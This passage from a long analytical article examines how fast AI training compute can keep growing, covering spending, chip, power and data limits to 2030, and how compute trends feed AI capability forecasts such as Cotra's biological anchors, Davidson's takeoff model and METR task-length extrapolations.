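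Analysts' forecasts for 2027 may well be too low again. But if the five companies kept raising their spending by 70% a year from $0.8 trillion, they would spend $2.3 trillion in 2028, or 7% of today's American GDP, and $6.7 trillion in 2030, or 20%. Some of that money goes abroad, but it is hard to see investors funding the later years unless AI has made the economy much larger. Spending growth will probably slow before the end of the decade, even if not when analysts currently expect.

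### The room left for the leading laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI illustrated in May 2026 how long this could last. Suppose the two have 20% of the world's AI compute (they probably had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025). Their compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, so their share grows by a third each year:

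share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80%. In practice, the room for growth would run out earlier because Google, Meta and others need chips too.

The result depends on the ratio of two growth rates, and small changes in either make a big difference:

| Laboratories' growth | World's growth | Years to a 40% share | Years to an 80% share |
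|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |

Growth in the world's stock has since slowed to 2.6× a year, while spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If both laboratories' compute grew 4× a year, they would reach 80% of that stock in early 2029, but at 3× a year they would still be below half in 2030.

Once the laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's computing power, their own can grow only as fast as the total supply. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, keeping that supply growing 4× a year would require spending to grow 4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7× a year. Starting from Epoch AI's guess of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible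 only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A laboratory can also do larger training runs without increasing its research budget, by giving them a larger share of its compute. If final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, raising that share to half would make the largest run five times bigger. That is only one year of growth on the current trend, and the laboratory would have to give up many of its experiments.

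### Physical limits to 2030

Developers can't buy more chips than manufacturers produce, however much money they have. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030. It assumed that one developer could get about 10% to 40% of the available chips or power, and that runs would last two to nine months. The last column of this table shows when training compute would reach each estimate if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level.

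| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Reached at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
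| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | end of 2030 to early 2033 |

Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. If training compute grew 4× a year from Grok 4, it would reach that size in late 2029. At 5× a year, it would do so in spring 2029. Since the estimates are for what the world could have built by 2030, less supply would be available for a run before then.

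The study's growth assumption has held up reasonably well. Growth of 4× a year from the largest training runs of August 2024 gives about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used almost three times that. The same growth rate gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for December 2026, which is more than twice the largest known run. Developers may, however, have trained larger models without disclosing it.

**Packaging and memory.** A packaging plant makes an AI chip by joining processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, so that data can move between them quickly. In 2024, packaging capacity and memory were both scarcer than the silicon wafers that processors come from. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it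 by 60% a year through 2026. One analyst firm expected memory production to grow 45% a year.

From this, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made would grow 30% to 100% a year. It also assumed that each new chip would be 44% faster, so computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5× a year, in the upper half of that range.

This limit already affects the market. Memory makers have raised prices steeply, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that only three companies supply most of the world's memory. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn reported in June that TSMC's chief executive expected the company to fall short of demand for several years. So far the shortage has not stopped the growth. The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs nearly 20 million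 H100-equivalents. If one developer gets a fifth of all chips, the world would need a stock of about 100 million for such a run. If the stock keeps growing 2.6× a year, it will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

**Electric power.** Epoch AI estimated the power for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The future run is 5,000 times as large. Chips that are four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic that halves the energy per operation and a run three times as long reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

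27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounds this to 6. In a later white paper, Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, expect the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Longterm Wiki. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes another Epoch AI projection, in which the leading machine of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 gigawatts.

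No single site comes close to that yet. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle in Indiana, one of the largest, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power. A developer can split a training run among several sites, with each site working on part of a batch and then exchanging weight updates with the others. The study calculated that even data centres on opposite sides of the United States could exchange updates quickly enough. Laying more optical fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

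The study now looks too cautious about total power. It expected that by 2030 the best-supplied American company could use about 8 gigawatts for one training run, out of 30 gigawatts for all AI in the country. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and some outside forecasters expect it and Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. These totals cover more than a single run, but they are growing much faster than the 47% a year that Epoch AI assumed for AI data centres.

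Power is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimated that if developers paid for all the new gas plants themselves, this would add about 20% to their hardware costs in 2024 and 40% by 2030. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and getting a grid connection for a new power station in the United States takes about five.

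A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will be running at the end of 2028 need to be under construction by the end of 2026. This makes the next two years easier to forecast than the years after them. A collapse in investment would also take time to affect the supply of compute, because companies would probably finish many of the sites they had already paid for.

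Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site doubled every seven months. If that continued, the record would rise from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 20 million around January 2029. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. Even with efficiency improving 28% a year, a site with 20 million would need about 10 gigawatts, twice the most that Epoch AI thought likely for one site by 2030. Either the record will grow more slowly or developers will spread their largest training runs over several sites.

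**Training data.** Developers also need enough text to train on. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, while the largest known training sets then had about 15 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, the whole web would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

6 × 25 × 10^12 × 500 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP

If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, a training run will need all the text on the web in the autumn of 2028. The date depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of only 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP would use all the web's text, and the date would come 1.4 years earlier.

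Other sources of data push this limit back. Images and video might add as much as all the text does, though nobody knows how much they help with reasoning. Training on the same data several times also helps, as does synthetic data, especially where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI guessed that good enough synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed for a training run. Its estimate leaves out synthetic data and still spans more than three orders of magnitude. Data is therefore the least certain of these limits, and is more likely to make training more expensive than to end its growth.

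Latency limits how large a training run can be, because the run has to process its batches one after another and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the layers and between the chips. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further helps little. Epoch AI calculated that this limit is at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP, so power, chips or money would almost certainly stop the growth first.

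### Why a long run loses to a later start

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. This stops being worthwhile once a training run lasts about nine months, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish on the same day.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked this out for a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T. If computing per dollar improves at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S gets

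compute = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time zero. Starting later raises the exponential term and shortens the time left. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best length is

L = 1 / g

With hardware progress alone, at g = 0.281 a year, the best length is 3.6 years. Better methods shorten it a lot, because a developer usually has to choose the method at the start of a run. Epoch AI has since updated the rates to 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× for methods:

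L = 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year gets only about 6% less effective compute than a run of the best length, but a run of 18 months gets 30% less and a run of two years gets 54% less.

With training time growing about 1.4× a year, Epoch AI expects frontier language models to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5× a year to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster if they can get enough of them.

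*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* used 95 past runs to test whether developers behave this way. On average, the runs used GPUs that were two and a half years old, which makes little sense if developers were timing them to get the best hardware. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no improvement. The formula also counts the full price of the chips against a single run. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they and other researchers did not plan runs this way.

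The longest training run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. In a reply, a member of Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. That seems right, because a company can notice that a model it started 18 months ago is out of date without using the formula. Faster progress in methods would shorten the limit further. At 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length is under six months.

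### Regulation, opposition and pauses

People can also decide to stop the growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend, along with investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy. Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections raised concern about stricter rules for American data centres, though Goldman Sachs thought the risk to AI investment was limited.

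Local opposition mostly affects where data centres are built and how long they take to build. When Amazon wanted 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its site in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. Disputes like this can delay a site for years. A developer can often build elsewhere, but if enough places refuse, the total supply will be smaller too.

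If training compute grows fivefold a year, a deliberate three-month pause in training leaves it at 5^(−0.25), or about two thirds, of where it would have been. It stays three months behind if growth then resumes at the old rate. But the developer keeps receiving chips during the pause, so its next training run could catch up. A limit on building data centres or buying chips would have a more lasting effect.

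### What happens if spending stops growing

Compute keeps growing when spending is flat, because each year's money buys better chips. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies added about 13 million that year. Suppose they add 2.5 times as many in 2026 and then freeze their spending, while computing per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year:

| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at end of year (millions) | Growth of stock |
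|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 50 | 103 | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 74 | 177 | 1.7× |
| 2029 | 110 | 287 | 1.6× |
| 2030 | 164 | 452 | 1.6× |

Growth falls gradually towards 1.49× a year, the rate at which price-performance improves. It starts higher because the purchases of 2026 and 2027 are large compared with the existing stock. Retiring old chips would lower the totals but not the final growth rate, as long as chips' working life stayed the same. The consensus forecast in Vanguard is close to this case, with one more big increase in spending in 2027 before it levels off.

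Chips might also improve more slowly. Epoch AI's headroom argument uses a longer-run improvement rate of about 30% a year, and the shortages of 2026 showed that computing can become more expensive for a time. Power would still be a limit even if spending stayed flat, because computing per dollar improves faster than computing per watt (1.49× a year against 1.28×). Each year's purchases would therefore need about 16% more electricity than the last.

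If a developer's training budget stayed flat and its training runs stopped getting longer, its training compute would grow about 1.5× a year. A 25-fold increase would then take about eight years, compared with two at 5× a year.

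## Turning compute growth into a forecast of AI capability

To predict when AI will reach a given capability, forecasters estimate how much compute it requires, project how much compute developers will be able to afford each year, and find the year when the affordable amount first exceeds the requirement. Affordable compute is easier to project because there are records of past prices and spending. Nobody has yet trained an AI that can do everything a person can, so there is no record of how much compute that takes. Since the 1980s, forecasters have based their estimates of this requirement on the human brain.

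### Moravec's comparison with the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010 and predicted human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not follow.

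Moravec's estimate came from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose calculations scientists understood best. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains a later version. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection:

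1 million fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s. An H100 costs $26,000 and does about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That price isn't cheap, and an instruction isn't exactly one FLOP, but his hardware forecast was good.

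Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the computation needed to create one. A single H100 may match his figure for the brain, but training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Forecasters still disagree about how much AI progress depends on hardware and how much on ideas.

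### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI here means AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to something like 30%. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, made six estimates, each starting from a biological quantity, or "anchor".

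Three of them assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size and use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per second of human-speed thinking. Cotra estimated the brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied by ten, because she expected human-designed models to be less efficient than the brain. D is the number of examples the model needs. She estimated about 3 × 10^14 parameters from the ratio of compute to parameters in existing networks, and about 22 trillion examples from scaling laws.

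H is the "effective horizon", which is how long the model must run before the training process can tell whether it did well. A language model finds out after every token. A model learning to manage a project might have to work for months first. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the requirement is

10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

With a horizon of one year, it is about 7 × 10^36. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, because she found anything from one second to several years plausible.

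The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take a person roughly 100 lifetimes to read. The genome anchor keeps a brain-sized model but bases the number of examples on the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with the brainpower of a tiny worm, for 10^16 seconds:

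10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

| Anchor | Rough middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome, with year-long examples | 10^32 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
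| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement. The midpoint of the whole distribution falls at about 10^34 FLOP, 20 million times the compute of Grok 4.

She also ruled out amounts below 10^23 FLOP, which the largest training run of 2019 used, and lowered the odds of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have done it already. Grok 4 has since been trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, near the top of that range, without making the economy grow at 30% a year.

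To find when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra projected three trends:

1. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and this would double every 2.5 years.
2. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The cost would then double every two years until about 2040, and later level off at around 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
3. Better methods would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

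Cotra based the spending forecast on what the largest technology companies could raise. They held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and she thought they could borrow up to half their market value, which was nearly $1 trillion. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the model's result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050.

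### The 2022 revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forward to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar to AI that could do most machine-learning research, which she thought would quickly help build AI that could do everything else. Such an AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more likely. She also gave weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

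She also lowered her estimate of the starting price, because newer chips, discounts for big customers and higher utilisation together meant that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4).

The comments under the update raise a problem with fixing the model's size in advance. The Chinchilla rule, published after Cotra's report, calls for 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens, about 270 times as many as Cotra had assumed. A discovery that made training more efficient therefore pushed the forecast later. One commenter found this absurd, since developers could instead build a model smaller than a brain. That objection seems right, and the problem is a serious weakness in any estimate that takes its model size from biology.

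Another commenter noticed that Cotra's probability of transformative AI rose by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only one point a year in the following decade. She replied that this could make sense because spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades. She argued that transformative AI was therefore more likely to arrive during the boom than in any later period of similar length.

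### The assumptions against the record

| | Cotra in 2020 | Estimates by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing per dollar | 1.32× a year | 1.49× a year (2023–2025) |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $370 million (Grok 4) |
| Growth in that cost | 1.41× a year after 2025 | 2.4× to 3.5× a year |
| Compute saved by better methods | 1.2× to 1.4× a year | about 3× a year |

Her projection for 2025 was accurate. At her original prices, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP by then, so a billion dollars would pay for a run of 4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. This was partly luck, because her estimate of spending was nearly three times too high and her estimate of computing per dollar was about three times too low. Her 2022 correction overshot, implying 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, while Grok 4 got about 1.4 × 10^18.

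The growth rates she used for later years were much too low. To see how much each one matters, suppose transformative AI needs 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, and start from her 4 × 10^26 in 2025:

| Growth in affordable compute | Savings from better methods | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.86× a year (Cotra) | 1.3× a year (Cotra) | 2043 |
| 5× a year | 1.3× a year | 2033 |
| 1.86× a year | 3× a year | 2032 |
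| 5× a year | 3× a year | 2029 |

This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, and it gives an earlier date than her model does even with her own rates. But correcting either rate moves the date by a decade or more while the brain-based requirement stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also identifies her estimate of how fast methods would improve as the main error. Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a simple test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

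The same model can also give much later dates when it uses forecasts from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* takes forecasts from about 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction contests. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. Using their forecasts in Cotra's model, with her training requirements unchanged, moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4, released less than five months after the tournament ended, had cost about $40 million.

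### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that the approach was unsound, whatever numbers went into it. In his view, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third.

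Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's computation with forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how brains compute.

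He also argued that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Cotra had estimated the computing power needed for a method that people already knew how to describe, but researchers keep looking for methods that need less and rarely forget what they have learned. He argued that adding a parameter for steady improvement wouldn't fix this, because the eventual method might use computing power in a completely different way. He added that 2050 was 30 years away, which fit an old observation that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years in the future.

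Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. He said she had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by the method whose cost she estimated, or that her compute estimates determined when it would arrive. In a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds on timelines.

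Cotra's probabilities fit that reading. She gave an 80% chance that the compute in her long-horizon estimate would be enough, and a 90% chance for her evolution estimate. If those probabilities are sensible, a forecaster can use the two estimates as rough upper limits on the compute required, without knowing what developers will eventually build. Yudkowsky's claim that the requirement should fall is compatible with an upper limit. His energy comparison is a stronger challenge, because it gives a reason to doubt that we can learn anything about the limit from biology.

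Events since then support part of each side's case. Methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed, as Yudkowsky's argument about the direction of error suggested they would. He gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of a technique that might need less compute, though he didn't expect them to succeed, and they are now common. But so far the gains have come from developing and scaling up deep learning, as Cotra expected, and no completely different method has replaced it.

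### Adding feedback from AI itself

Cotra treated growth in spending and improvements in methods as trends that AI itself does not affect. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI changes both. As AI systems automate more tasks, they attract more investment and do some of the research that improves chips and training methods. This lets developers build better systems, which automate more tasks.

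The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a developer uses five times as many operations and each one achieves three times as much, effective compute grows 15-fold. Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 1% of economic tasks to 20% takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and that going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he expected the second stage to last about three years.

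*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) replaced two of the model's inputs. It raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5× a year to about 12×, based on Epoch AI's data. That change alone moved the predicted date of full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Extrapolating from that guess with Davidson's ratios lowered the model's compute requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. With both changes, the model predicted full automation in late 2028.

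Crox put the systems of 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP, so without any feedback the remaining growth would take

ln(2 × 10^32 / 10^27) / ln 12 ≈ 4.9 years

That gives late 2029, so the two new inputs account for nearly all of the change from 2040. The requirement depends most on the guess of 2.5%, which Crox admitted is hard to ground in data. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable, and his scenarios gave dates from 2026 to 2035.

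### AI 2027 and the length of tasks

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027. It comes with supporting forecasts, including one of how much computing power the leading companies would have. Computing power matters because automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* later adjusted the scenario for the slower progress seen in 2025, which moved the takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At that point, one author expected full coding automation in 2029 and another in the early 2030s. By *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their forecast dates had become slightly earlier again.

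Their newer model still follows Cotra's basic procedure, but it starts from the performance of existing AI systems instead of the brain. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete. The forecasters estimate how long those tasks must become before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and use that length to set the effective compute required. The forecast therefore depends on a quantity that researchers can measure every few months, but it also assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work, where goals are often less clear.

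Other forecasters extrapolate task length directly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days to calculate that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years later. That is 8.6 doublings, or nearly 400-fold growth, from tasks of about 26 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours. The forecast includes no figure for compute, but it depends on compute continuing to grow, and according to the article that growth will probably start to slow near the end of those four years.

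We can estimate the effect of a slowdown by assuming that task length depends only on effective compute. Effective compute has been growing 15× a year, or 3.9 doublings, while task length doubled 2.15 times a year, so each doubling of effective compute gave 0.55 doublings of task length. If spending stops growing at the start of 2028 and only price-performance improves, physical compute grows 1.49× a year instead of 5×. If methods keep improving 3× a year, task length then doubles every 10 months, and AI reaches month-long tasks in late 2030 instead of August 2029.

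But researchers need compute to discover better methods. If progress in methods slows by the same proportion as compute growth, the date moves to mid-2034. A straight line through past task lengths can't distinguish between these cases, because compute and methods were both improving quickly while METR collected the data.

### A toy forecast

Suppose, purely for illustration, that some capability needs a training run of 10^30 FLOP and that methods don't improve. The starting point is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, so compute has to grow 2,000-fold. At 5× a year, this takes

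ln 2,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.7 years

and the capability arrives in early 2030. Now suppose that spending stops growing at the start of 2028. By then, compute has grown for 2.5 years:

5 × 10^26 × 5^2.5 ≈ 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP

The remaining 36-fold increase has to come from price-performance alone:

ln 36 / ln 1.49 ≈ 9 years

The capability then arrives in about 2037, seven years later. Changing the other inputs gives these dates:

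| | Fast growth continues | Spending flat from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | early 2030 | 2037 |
| Requirement of 10^29 FLOP | late 2028 | early 2031 |
| Requirement of 10^31 FLOP | late 2031 | late 2042 |
| Fast growth of 4× a year instead of 5× | early 2031 | mid-2038 |
| Price-performance growing 1.3× a year after 2028 | – | mid-2041 |

The forecast depends most on how long spending keeps growing. Each extra year of fast growth brings the later date forward by about three years. The effect of an error in the compute requirement also depends on spending growth, as the rows for 10^29 and 10^31 FLOP show. Even early 2030 may be too optimistic for the original requirement of 10^30 FLOP, since Epoch AI judged that the largest feasible training run by 2030 would be about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a fifth of that.

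The real requirements are uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. Cotra's anchors range from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP. Compute growing 5× a year would take 20 years to cover that range, far longer than spending could sustain that rate.

Better methods can reduce the effect of a spending freeze. If they cut the compute required threefold each year, the original 10^30 FLOP capability arrives in 2028 whether or not spending stops growing. A capability that needs 10^33 FLOP with 2025 methods arrives in late 2030 if spending keeps growing and in early 2033 if spending levels off in 2028. If methods also stop improving in 2028, it arrives in 2047.

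## Checking how much of AI progress compute explains

The forecasts in the previous section multiplied physical compute by the gain from better methods and assumed that capability would rise with the product. Researchers can check this assumption against past models. They know roughly how much compute many of these models used, when they came out and how they scored on tests, so they can estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute.

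### Measuring better methods

Researchers call the progress that more compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. If a model from 2020 took 10^22 FLOP to reach some score and a model from 2022 took 10^21, methods became ten times as efficient in two years. The name is slightly misleading because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

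*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites two major estimates of algorithmic progress. In image recognition, OpenAI's 2020 study "AI and efficiency" found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of 1.7× a year. In language models, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an improvement of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×, and about 22,000-fold in all.

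Ho has since criticized his own estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives its 95% interval as 1.5× to 64× a year. One way to get such an estimate is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With few models, this method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to an improvement of 5^12, or 240-million-fold, a year.

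The other way is to fit a formula for performance to many models at once. Ho's 2024 formula relied on the false assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. Most estimates also miss much of the gain from post-training. Ho's best guess including post-training is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated 16× to 60× a year.

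*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho's halving time of eight months, or about 3× a year, with a guess of six months by Anthropic's chief executive and an estimate of seven and a half months from a study of prices. The agreement may be a coincidence rather than independent support for the 3× figure, because the price study measured the cost of running finished models, which could fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them.

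### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements one at a time with older techniques, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

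The researchers then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The loss of each falls as a power of compute, but the Transformer's falls more steeply. If the exponents are α_T for the Transformer and α_L for the LSTM, the efficiency gain from switching is proportional to

C^(1 − α_L / α_T)

where C is the compute that the LSTM uses. Since α_T is larger, the gain grows with C. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times at a harder one.

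Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, the gain from the switch was 352×. Training on more data relative to model size, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, gave another 3.7×, and this gain also grows with compute. All other improvements combined gave 2.6×. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, and the two that grow with compute account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20×, or about 1.3× a year.

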